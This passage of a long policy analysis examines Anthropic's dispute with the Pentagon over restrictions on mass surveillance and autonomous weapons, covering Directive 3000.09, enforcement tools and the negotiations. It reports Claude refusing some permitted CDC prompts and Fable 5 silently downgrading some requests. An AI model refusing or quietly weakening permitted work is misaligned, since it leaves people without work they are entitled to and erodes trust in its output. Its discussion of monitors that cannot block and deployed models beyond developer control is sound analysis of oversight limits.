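| Stops per day, after ordinary software groups the points | 10 | Assumption |
| Web pages visited per day | 40 | Assumption |
| Lines to read per person per year | 18,250 | (10 + 40) × 365 |
| Analyst's reading speed | 3 seconds a line | Assumption |
| Analyst's cost, including overheads | $75 an hour | Assumption |
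| Analyst's working year | 1,800 hours | Assumption |
| Length of a line | 30 tokens | Assumption |
| Model's price for reading | $3 per million tokens | Assumption |
| Model's price for writing | $15 per million tokens | Assumption |
| Length of the model's profile of each person | 1,000 tokens | Assumption |

An analyst needs 18,250 × 3 seconds, or about 15.2 hours, to read a year of one person's data, at a cost of about $1,141. The model reads 547,500 tokens for $1.64 and writes a profile for another 1.5 cents, about $1.66 in all. The analyst's figure excludes time to write a profile, so it slightly understates the human cost.

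| People covered | Analysts | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,141 | $1.66 |
| 1 million | $1.14 billion, or about 8,450 analysts for a year | $1.66 million |
| 270 million, roughly every US adult | $308 billion, or about 2.3 million analysts for a year | $448 million |

To read every adult's records, the Pentagon would need nearly three times as many analysts as it has civilian employees, of whom The Intercept counts nearly 800,000. With an AI model, the same reading would cost less than half a billion dollars, almost 700 times less than with analysts.

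The model would still be cheaper than analysts even if these assumptions were far off. If the model costs ten times as much, because the agency uses a more expensive one or runs it repeatedly, and the analysts read ten times as fast, the model still costs about a seventh as much as the analysts. If the model flags 1% of the million people and analysts read those 10,000 files in full, the checking costs about $11.4 million, nearly seven times as much as the model's reading. An agency short of money would be tempted to skip this check, and the model's mistakes would then harm innocent people.

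The figures leave out the cost of running a model on classified systems and the price of the data, which could exceed the cost of reading it. The comparison with analysts also exaggerates what is new, because long before language models, agencies had databases that could list within seconds every phone that visited an address. A model lowers the cost of judgement, such as working out from someone's visits and web pages that they are probably ill or organising a strike. So the calculation supports Anthropic's claim about scale, but mainly for analysis that used to require a person to read and interpret the records. It doesn't show that any agency plans to do this.

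### The words nobody has defined

The restriction turns on the words "mass", "surveillance" and "domestic", and the public record of the Pentagon's terms defines none of them.

"Mass" could describe how much data an agency collects or how much it looks at. An agency that buys records on 50 million people in order to look up 20 has collected data on a mass scale but searched for only a few people. If only searches count, the clause allows almost any purchase, but if collection counts, it could prohibit buying a standard commercial dataset for a single legitimate inquiry. There is also no obvious number of people at which surveillance becomes mass surveillance.

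Intelligence lawyers may use the word "surveillance" more narrowly than the public does. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that he doubted the Pentagon would apply the word to compiling dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but his doubt is consistent with how the Pentagon's manual treats purchased data. If he is right, a promise not to conduct surveillance might not cover compiling such dossiers, the activity that worries Anthropic most.

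Limits that depend on intention leave another gap. In March 2013 James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that the NSA did "not wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked a few months later showed that the agency routinely collected vast quantities of such data. A ban on deliberate surveillance, such as the one OpenAI later announced, may not cover the many messages from Americans that agencies hold but classify as collected incidentally.

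"Domestic" could refer to where a person is or who they are. The phrase in Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon, "mass surveillance of Americans", suggests the second meaning, which would protect an American living in Berlin but not a French student in Boston. Under Section 702, by contrast, agencies may not target anyone they believe to be in the United States, so the student has some protection while she is in the country. The word "Americans" is also ambiguous, because it might cover only citizens, whereas "U.S. persons", the term in Amodei's email, would include permanent residents.

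These limits give foreigners abroad almost no protection. According to Brookings, the prevailing legal view is that the Fourth Amendment does not protect them when US agencies target them. The warrant rule that civil liberties groups want for Section 702 would apply only to searches for Americans. Anthropic's consent rule does not help them either, because the Pentagon's terms relax it for foreign intelligence. If an agency lawfully targets someone in Lyon who uses an American email service, it may use Claude to read her messages.

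## What the autonomous weapons restriction forbids

Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare, like its ban on mass surveillance, matters only where it forbids something the government could otherwise do. This is easier to see for weapons than for surveillance, because the Pentagon has published rules on autonomous weapons, and they do not prohibit such weapons.

Those rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using force against it. The definition depends on who chooses the target, so a missile that steers itself to a ship an officer has picked is only semi-autonomous.

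By this definition, autonomous weapons are older than language models. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* suggests that Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, arguably qualifies. A newer example is the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can reportedly choose and hit targets without a radio link to an operator.

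### Three roles for a model

A language model can contribute to an attack in three ways. It can help analysts and planners without suggesting whom to attack, for example by summarising intercepted messages. It can propose targets that a person then approves or rejects. Or it can run a system that selects and attacks targets with no person deciding. The table splits this last role in two because the directive treats a weapon that an operator can stop as a special type of autonomous weapon.

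| What the model does | Who chooses the target | Category in Directive 3000.09 | Does Anthropic forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps analysts or planners | A person | None, since it is not a weapon | No |
| Proposes targets for approval | A person | Semi-autonomous, if the model is part of a weapon system | No |
| Selects and attacks while an operator watches and can stop it | The system | Operator-supervised autonomous | Unclear |
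| Selects and attacks with no person involved | The system | Autonomous | Yes, if the attack is lethal |

Anthropic's restriction does not forbid most military uses. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which responds to Anthropic's public arguments, describes the restriction as a red line against "fully autonomous weapons". Claude's reported use in the war in Iran also suggests the restriction allows a model to help with targeting. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the campaign.

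At that pace, people may approve targets without reviewing them carefully. A thousand attacks in a day is one every 86 seconds. Spending half an hour on each target would take 500 hours, or about 21 people working around the clock. A large headquarters could manage that, but a restriction on "lethal autonomous warfare" does not specify how carefully a person must review each target. A ban on autonomous weapons also would not prevent a person from approving a strike based on a bad record. Early in the war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data was out of date. NOTUS does not attribute the mistake to Claude.

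It can also be unclear whether a person approved a target or left the choice to a machine. Under the directive, an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. Just Security describes a commander who sends a swarm of drones after a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search for them one by one, it is uncertain whether the commander still chose the targets.

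A weapon can change category without a change to its hardware. The Altius drones made by Anduril, a US defence company, can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision to attack. A restriction on use suits this situation better than a restriction on products, because the same drone could comply with the rule or break it depending on how it is used.

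Two words in Anthropic's restriction are ambiguous. "Lethal" might exclude a system that only shoots down missiles, because nobody is aboard them. "Autonomous" might include a weapon that picks its own targets while an operator watches. The Pentagon counts that weapon as autonomous, but someone who mainly wants human oversight might accept it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California summarised the restriction without settling either point.

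### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must try each weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must keep to the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or request more input from the operator.

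Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic and asked it to drop its restriction, holds the research post, so he also helps decide which autonomous weapons the department develops.

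Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including semi-autonomous ones and certain defensive systems. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't apply to autonomous cyber operations. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it also doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

The directive does not define an "appropriate" level of human judgment. US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. A gun that defends a ship in open water needs less supervision than a drone over a city. But the vagueness makes it hard for an outsider to show that a weapon breaks the rule.

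Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. One told NOTUS that, under it, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, corrected the same belief about the original 2012 version, which neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The 2023 version does neither, and it allows a weapon that has passed its reviews to select targets without an operator.

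"Any lawful use" would therefore let the Pentagon put Claude in an autonomous weapon, as long as the weapon's use complied with the law of war. The directive would still apply, but the department wrote it and can rewrite it without asking Congress or a supplier. Anthropic's restriction mostly concerns future weapons. Just Security knew of no reports that the US military had deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons, although the department has not directly denied doing so.

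The directive is also poorly suited to software that proposes targets, because its rules apply to weapon systems. Just Security says it is unclear how those rules apply to AI agents that plan operations and recommend actions to a commander. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Until the Pentagon does so, a model that proposes targets from a planning system may fall outside both the directive's testing rules and Anthropic's restriction.

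On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. The memorandum calls for an update that respects the chain of command, but does not specify whether to loosen or tighten the requirement for human judgment. As of early December no revised directive appears to be public, although the department could have issued one without releasing it.

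The department is preparing to buy many more unmanned weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that a new command for them should begin operating by 1 October 2027. People can fly unmanned weapons remotely, so the weapons need not choose their own targets. But remote control requires a radio link, which an enemy can jam, so a military with many drones has a strong reason to make some of them autonomous.

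### The reliability argument

Anthropic told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and a mistake could have grave consequences. In an email of 15 January 2026, Amodei wrote that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He added that Anthropic was not second-guessing the department's expertise in its own operations.

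A more reliable model would weaken this argument, though not the one against mass surveillance. But reliability may not be Anthropic's only concern about weapons. In an essay that January, Amodei called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". A perfectly reliable weapon would not remove that danger, because a government could still use it against its own citizens.

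If the restriction is temporary, somebody has to decide when it should end, but the two sides were arguing about reliability without an agreed way to measure it. The court's account of the emails mentions neither an error rate for Claude nor a standard a future model would have to meet. The directive has no number either. It calls for reducing the risk of unintended attacks "to acceptable levels", and specifies that this doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never attacking.

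The same model can be safe in one setting and disastrous in another, so a single accuracy figure would not settle the argument. Suppose a model recognises 99% of real targets and mistakes 1% of other objects for targets. The table applies these rates to two hypothetical situations.

| | Vehicles in a city | Objects approaching a ship under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Objects the model examines | 10,000 | 100 |
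| Real targets among them | 100 | 95 |
| Real targets it selects | 99 | 94 |
| Other objects it selects by mistake | 99 | 0.05 on average |
| Share of its selections that are mistakes | 50% | About 0.05% |

In the city, half of the vehicles the model selects are harmless, because harmless vehicles vastly outnumber targets. If people checked every selection and caught 90% of the mistakes, about 10 harmless vehicles would remain selected instead of 99. At sea, checking would prevent almost no mistakes and would take time that the crew may not have.

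The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which favors the model. Copies of one model tend to share its weaknesses, so an enemy who learned to disguise a truck could fool a whole fleet of drones. Good results in a simulated battle would also be only partial evidence. The directive requires testing the complete weapon, including its hardware and operator controls.

### The department's objections

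Any rule that a person must decide when to fire is hardest to apply to missile and drone defence. If dozens of missiles approach a ship at once, the crew may have only seconds to respond, and waiting for someone to approve each shot could get them killed. The directive allows for this by exempting defensive systems from senior review if they protect crewed bases, ships or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", aim only at objects such as missiles, and let an operator step in.

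This objection is strong against a ban on all autonomous weapons but weaker against Anthropic's restriction. Shooting down an uncrewed drone is arguably not lethal. Harpy can pick out some military targets without a language model, so the department could probably defend a ship without Claude. OpenAI argues that its models could not power fully autonomous weapons because it offers them only through the cloud. But a future defence might rely on a language model to coordinate many weapons at once, and some attackers fly crewed aircraft. The restriction's wording does not make clear whether it would apply in those cases, and an officer planning for them would want to know in advance.

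The department's broader objection is that the military, not a vendor, should judge when a weapon is ready. At a meeting in February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but rejected any supplier veto. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that the June memorandum makes the chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for the use of AI. Commanders answer for a bad strike in a way that a software company does not. They also have reason to avoid unreliable weapons, which can kill the troops who use them. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about another update because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability.

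Anthropic is also badly placed to judge a finished weapon. It can test Claude, but it doesn't see how the department uses it, and a weapon's safety depends just as much on its sensors, its operators and the orders they follow. But Anthropic knows Claude's weaknesses better than any customer does. A sensible review would need both Anthropic's knowledge of the model and the department's knowledge of the weapon, whoever made the final decision.

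The military's claim to judge readiness also depends on having enough people to do the testing, and recent evidence on staffing is discouraging. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In February 2026 the Pentagon's responsible-AI office had filled three of its ten authorised posts. By April the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible-AI plan, and the directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with that plan.

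The office that oversees realistic weapons testing also faces a two-thirds funding cut under the Pentagon's budget request, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June, a Senate committee approved a bill that would write the directive's review process into law and make the same office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work as expected.

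## How a use restriction can be enforced after a model is handed over

Anthropic's two restrictions are promises by the customer about how it will use Claude, and the customer holds nearly all the evidence of whether it keeps them. A developer's ability to enforce such restrictions depends mostly on where the model runs. The developer can read requests, block some of them and close accounts when the model runs on servers it controls, but it may learn nothing about how the model is used on a classified military network.

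### Seven ways to enforce a limit

The simplest way to enforce a use restriction is a promise in the contract. A promise can't detect or physically prevent a violation, but it can cover things that software can't recognise, such as a project's purpose. It works mainly through the customer's own staff. An agency lawyer who knows about the clause may refuse to approve a project that would break it. If the agency goes ahead anyway and the developer finds out, the developer has grounds to complain, sue or end the contract.

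Developers also train models to refuse certain tasks. This behavior is part of the model, so it works even on a network with no outside connection. According to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude to follow a document called a "constitution", whose principles include respect for individual privacy and political freedom. A refusal can stop a task immediately, but it doesn't alert the developer.

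Training works best when the text of a request reveals the problem, as it usually does when someone asks for help making a nerve agent. Whether a request breaks one of Anthropic's two restrictions depends more on circumstances. A request to summarise one person's movements may not show whether the agency suspects that person of spying or is profiling a whole city. A request to identify a vehicle in a photograph may not show whether an officer will check the answer before a weapon fires.

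Classifiers are separate programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. A developer can adjust a classifier without retraining the model. But classifiers also rely mostly on text, so they too have trouble accounting for the circumstances of a request, and a strict one blocks legitimate work.

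A developer that can read logs of past requests is more likely to spot mass surveillance, because it can see the volume of requests. It still can't tell the users' intent from the logs. In a 2026 report described by Common Dreams, Anthropic disclosed that over eight months it had banned several accounts whose users were doing research that could contribute to biological weapons. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* notes that the company doesn't know whether those users were trying to make a weapon, since the same research can lead to a medicine. An intelligence agency's logs would be even harder to interpret, because the orders that make a search lawful may be classified. The agency also has good reason to keep its logs from a private company, because they could reveal its targets and sources.

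A developer that controls a model's hosting can switch the model off. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all users after the White House ordered a ban on their use by foreign nationals. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries. The suspension cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, and it showed that a government can use a developer's ability to switch off a model for the government's own purposes.

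Developer staff who work alongside the users could learn things that no log contains, such as why an agency wants an analysis or whether anyone reviews a list of targets. They could also object before a project starts. But they would see only the projects the customer let them join, and secrecy rules could prevent them from telling their employer what they saw. OpenAI says its Pentagon agreement combines several of these enforcement methods.

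The developer's last resort is to terminate the contract. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, so it has been willing to lose customers. If the customer runs the model on its own network, termination ends its right to use the model and its supply of new versions, but the customer still has to turn it off. The threat of termination is also weaker against a customer with other suppliers, such as the Pentagon, which had three.

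### What Anthropic can see and do with Claude Gov

In August 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California described what Anthropic can see and do once the Pentagon is using Claude Gov. The table applies the court's findings to the seven means of enforcement.

| Means | Anthropic's position with Claude Gov |
|---|---|
| Contract promise | The Pentagon's platform partners accepted both restrictions |
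| Trained refusals | Anthropic trains its models to follow human values, but cannot technically enforce the two restrictions |
| Classifiers | A monitor gives prompts a risk score but cannot block them |
| Logs | Anthropic cannot read the prompts or the risk scores |
| Control of hosting | Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model |
| Staff on site | The court mentions none, and limits Anthropic's role in deployment to providing the model |
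| Termination | Anthropic can stop supplying new models but cannot switch off the current one |

The court called the restrictions in the Pentagon's terms "a purely contractual limit". Its findings rest largely on sworn statements by two Anthropic executives, who had an interest in the outcome. But the government, which runs or supervises the systems involved and had strong reason to dispute the statements, offered no evidence against them.

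The monitor is an odd safeguard because the developer can't see its risk scores. The court did not specify who can. If the department or a contractor can read them, an auditor might use them to decide which uses to examine. Their value would depend on which uses the monitor rates as risky. A monitor designed to catch weapons research might not flag the analysis of purchased phone records.

A deployed Claude model also doesn't learn from its users or change by itself. Anthropic cannot send it a small update, as the maker of an ordinary program could, and has to train a replacement instead. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test the new model before anyone uses it for real work. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with people's answers and with the model's baseline results. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests.

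Classified systems usually have no connection to outside networks, which protects secrets and makes tampering harder. DevX's *Anthropic Says Pentagon-Deployed AI Immutable* points out that this isolation can also prevent a vendor from fixing bugs or correcting harmful behaviour. If Anthropic discovered that Claude Gov made a dangerous kind of mistake, it could warn the department and offer a better model, but it couldn't repair the deployed model.

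Anthropic had to emphasise its lack of control to defend itself. In March 2026 Emil Michael wrote that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic answered in an April filing that it had no "kill switch" and could not see how the department used the model, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. Michael had repeated the claim in a declaration of 17 March, but the one he signed a week later discussed only the risk from new versions, and government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". The lack of control that cleared Anthropic of this suspicion also leaves it with almost no way to enforce its restrictions.

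### How anyone would learn of a breach

If an agency used Claude to profile everyone in a city from purchased location data, Anthropic would see no prompts and receive no alert. The contractor that runs the platform might know more, particularly if it had built the tool, but it would have little reason to report a department it depends on for income. The breach would probably become known only through a leak, an audit or an oversight body.

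Leaks are unpredictable and often late. The NSA had been collecting Americans' data in bulk for years before Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. Leakers also risk prison, and they may be less willing to do so over a broken contract than over a broken law.

Inspectors general and congressional committees can audit classified work that a supplier can't see, but they mainly check whether an agency has obeyed the law and its own rules. Anthropic's restrictions matter most where the law permits the activity. An auditor could therefore find a use that Anthropic had prohibited and have no violation to report, unless the audit also covered Anthropic's terms. Even if the auditor did report it, the report might be classified, and Anthropic might never be able to use it in a dispute.

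The clause could still influence what the department does. Government lawyers read contracts, and many officials will avoid a use that their agency has agreed to rule out, even if nobody outside would notice. The Pentagon fought hard to remove the restrictions, which also suggests that officials expected to feel bound by them, although officials who object to any supplier veto might have fought just as hard over a clause they expected to ignore.

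### The refusals at the CDC and the fear of hidden limits

The government, by contrast, worries that limits trained into a model will stop legitimate work without warning. Its main example is the CDC, the health agency where Claude refused some prompts in 2025. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, reported that a Justice Department lawyer argued at a July hearing that the CDC had tried to use Claude for a permitted purpose and a guardrail had prevented it. The Pentagon feared a similar failure when the safety of troops and civilians was at stake. Judge Rita Lin replied that the CDC had been using a commercial model, which had restrictions.

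The court's order doesn't describe the refused prompts. A plausible guess is that the safeguards against biological weapons caused the refusals, since an agency that studies dangerous diseases might easily ask questions like the ones Anthropic trains Claude to refuse.

The episode supports the government's worry in one important respect, because it shows that permission to use a model for a task doesn't guarantee that the model will do it. The fix also took time. In an email sent to the Pentagon in December 2025 or later, Anthropic described the problem as "almost resolved".

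Claude's refusal at the CDC is weaker evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic built to refuse less and which the Pentagon tests before use. The CDC's staff also knew that Claude had refused, so they could complain or use another tool. Anthropic gave evidence that, apart from the talks over usage restrictions, its government customers had only praised Claude's performance.

An unnoticed limit would be more dangerous than an open refusal. The Justice Department lawyer contrasted a model with a rifle, which the military can take apart to check that it meets the specification. Nobody can inspect a large model that thoroughly. Anthropic could train a new moral position into the next version without mentioning it, so the military would have to worry about every new model. Lin asked whether drones were different, since any shipment of them could contain a hidden component. The lawyer answered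 that AI models are too large and opaque for the comparison to hold.

Anthropic's conduct gives this worry some support. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 had silently downgraded some requests, and that Anthropic changed course in June 2026 after a backlash. The company cited national security as one reason for such limits, saying it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their own AI. It also said the limits did not affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work. Fable 5 was a commercial product, and the limits were not aimed at the US military. But an analyst may rely on a weakened answer without realizing it was weakened, and would know to look elsewhere if the model had refused.

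Testing reduces the risk of hidden limits but doesn't eliminate it. If the Pentagon gives a new model 3,000 realistic prompts and it refuses none of them, testers can be 95% confident that the true refusal rate is below one in 1,000 (3 ÷ 3,000, by a standard statistical rule). At 100,000 requests a day, that result would still be consistent with up to about 100 daily refusals. The estimate assumes that the test prompts resemble the real ones, which is least likely in an unexpected crisis. It also counts only refusals that testers can recognise, so they might miss a subtly worse answer.

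The department could avoid new limits by keeping a model it has already tested, but only for a while. Judge Gregory Katsas said at a hearing in May that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A military that wants the best model must keep accepting new ones from the developer.

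An "any lawful use" term would not solve the problem of hidden limits in a model, because a contract term doesn't change how the model behaves. The government acknowledged this in a court filing, where it worried that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to suit its own moral and policy views, whatever the contract allowed. A customer with this worry needs a supplier it trusts, better tests, or a promise that the supplier will disclose every limit it trains into a model. This applies to any developer's model, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than its competitors.

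The contractual restrictions create a separate uncertainty about whether a use is permitted. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a vendor creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical product. Thayer's organisation is the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and he had filed a brief supporting the government in the appeal. Michael gave a possible example of such control, saying that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two restrictions.

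The restriction was only contractual, so Anthropic could not have blocked a use while a commander under attack waited for its answer. Unless Claude itself refused, the commander could have gone ahead without waiting and left the legal dispute for later. That does little to help an officer who wants to know beforehand that an order complies with the department's contracts. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond the usage restrictions.

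### The executive's question about a military operation

Both sides' worries came together in early 2026, when an Anthropic executive reportedly asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation.

In the government's account, the executive questioned whether the use was proper, although the terms Anthropic had agreed with the Pentagon's prime contractor clearly permitted it. The contractor became concerned simply because the executive had asked. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. At the July hearing, the Justice Department's lawyer refused to say what the executive had asked, because it concerned active military operations. He argued that no company executive should question how the military uses the technology, and that a "corporate moral judgment" of this kind might end up in a future version of the model.

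Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the appeal ruling. Press reports that the company placed in the court record said it had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the 3 January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's lawyer told Lin that one executive had spoken to one outside company and that nobody had tried to interfere. He added that a real saboteur would have agreed to everything and kept quiet.

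No one disputes that Amodei told the department, before the government imposed any penalty, that Anthropic had no objection to the use in question, or that Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it. On 26 February, Amodei said publicly that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations". That statement fits the episode only if the executive was asking for information rather than objecting.

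The public evidence doesn't establish what the executive's concern was. At the hearing, Lin asked whether the executive might have been wondering if Claude was a good choice for the job, and the government's lawyer said the record ruled that out. In her order a month later, Lin found that the record did not show whether the concern was about Claude's abilities, about morality or law, or about something else.

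The timing is unclear too. The government described an operation that was still under way, but eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reported that Anthropic's executives learned of Claude's role after the Venezuela raid. A question could distract the people running an operation while it was under way, but could not affect the outcome afterwards. eWeek also wrongly reported that the raid led Anthropic to establish its two red lines, when both restrictions were older than the raid.

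Whatever the executive meant, Anthropic could not have learned the details from Claude. It had to rely on news reports or on what a contractor or the department chose to tell it. Asking a contractor is one of the few ways a developer in this position can check whether a customer is keeping its promise, but the department treated the question as a reason to distrust the company. Other developers may conclude that not asking is safer. A contract could instead provide for regular reviews by people with security clearances after an operation ends, so that a developer could ask its questions without distracting a commander during a battle.

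## How US officials pressed Anthropic to drop the restrictions

The first complaints from officials reported in the press were about policing. Anthropic had turned down contractors working for federal law enforcement, and Albergotti reported in September 2025 that the company's ban on surveillance limited how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could use Claude. Switching to another model was not always practical, because in some cases Claude was the only leading model cleared for top-secret work.

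Anthropic was then offering Claude to federal agencies for $1, so officials had almost no revenue to withhold under that agreement, and their leverage was political. Two senior officials said anonymously that the refusals had deepened hostility to Anthropic inside an administration that promoted American AI companies and expected loyalty in return. One objected that the company was passing moral judgment on how law enforcement agencies do their jobs.

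Albergotti compared Claude with Microsoft Office, whose maker doesn't care whether an agency uses Excel to track weapons or pencils. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later made the same argument about aircraft, saying that the military decides where to fly a plane it buys from Boeing. The comparison works well against the surveillance restriction, since Anthropic objects to that use however well the model performs, but less well against the weapons restriction. There, Anthropic mostly argued that Claude was not yet fit for the job, and aircraft makers also tell customers what speeds and loads a plane can bear.

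Anthropic had other quarrels with the White House. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a *Washington Post* report, says that Anthropic promoted an AI safety bill in California while the White House was trying to override state AI laws. Amodei also said the administration's policy on exporting AI chips to China was like "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's top AI adviser, accused the company of "fear-mongering". Anthropic made some attempts to repair relations, and in February 2026 it announced that a veteran of Trump's first White House would join its board. These quarrels make it hard to tell how much of the later pressure came from military need.

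### The talks over GenAI.mil

According to Anthropic, the Pentagon first asked for "all lawful uses" in September 2025, when the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. It wanted Anthropic to remove every usage restriction, both for the department and for its contractors and subcontractors. The Pentagon's leverage was new business, since Anthropic needed an agreement to get Claude onto the platform. Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude elsewhere under the old terms.

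Michael gave his side of the talks in a podcast interview in August 2026. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026), a post by a sympathetic military blogger, transcribes part of it. Michael said that when he took charge of AI he found 25 pages of restrictions, including bans on battlefield management and on defending against a missile attack, and at first thought nobody could have read the contract before agreeing to it. He was speaking months after the talks had failed, while the department was still fighting Anthropic in court, so his account is hardly neutral. But a long list of prohibitions written for the public would have looked strange to war planners.

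Anthropic agreed to drop most of the list. The public accounts do not itemise what it gave up, but by the winter the dispute had narrowed from 25 pages to two uses. Anthropic was also willing to make exceptions within those two. The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* quotes a separate interview in which Michael recalled putting one scenario after another to the company and hearing "we'll give you an exception for that".

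He found this unworkable because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. Another Pentagon official put it more bluntly in February: "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." This is a serious objection for anyone designing a weapon that will stay in service for decades, because the design would depend on permission the supplier has not yet granted. But it applied to only part of Anthropic's proposal, since the company was by then offering a general permission with two exclusions, and the military would need case-by-case exceptions only for uses within those exclusions.

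### The disputed answer about missiles

The best-known exchange of the negotiations concerned a hypothetical attack on the United States. Michael said he first described a drone swarm approaching a base where a thousand soldiers were asleep, and asked whether the military could use AI to tell decoys from real drones and aim a laser at them. By his account, Anthropic's representatives thought they could work on that. He then asked about a Chinese hypersonic missile that the military had two minutes to shoot down, and they told him to call. Michael said 20 people in the room heard the answer.

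An Anthropic spokesman called the story "patently false" in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026). The spokesman said every version of the contract language that Anthropic proposed would have allowed missile defence. The accounts that favour the department also differ on details. Michael's sworn declaration dates the meeting to 4 December 2025, while the *Post* report places it in January. The weapon is a hypersonic missile in some versions and an intercontinental ballistic missile in another.

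These discrepancies don't show that Michael invented the exchange, since people often misremember a meeting's date. The larger problem is how much the department later relied on it. In an internal memorandum in March 2026, Michael wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that, in his declaration, he based that phrase on the company's remark about calling. Anthropic denies ever asking for an approval role.

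Both sides may have been describing the same conversation. A software company that says "call us" might mean that the two parties could agree on new exceptions as cases came up, which is how commercial contracts usually develop. An officer who has just heard "two minutes" would imagine asking a company for permission while a missile was in the air. If Anthropic's representatives did say anything like "call us", it was a bad answer to that question, even if their written drafts already allowed the use.

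After that, missile defence should not have prevented an agreement, and Amodei told the Pentagon again in February that Claude could automate it. But Michael also rejected the distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, on which such an exception depends. He told Amodei that the military saw "no distinction" between them, in an email quoted by Dellinger (2026) in *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic*. Many weapons can serve both purposes. But the department's directive on autonomous weapons draws a similar line when it exempts certain defensive systems from senior review, so the distinction must have some meaning to the military.

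### The January memorandum and the emails

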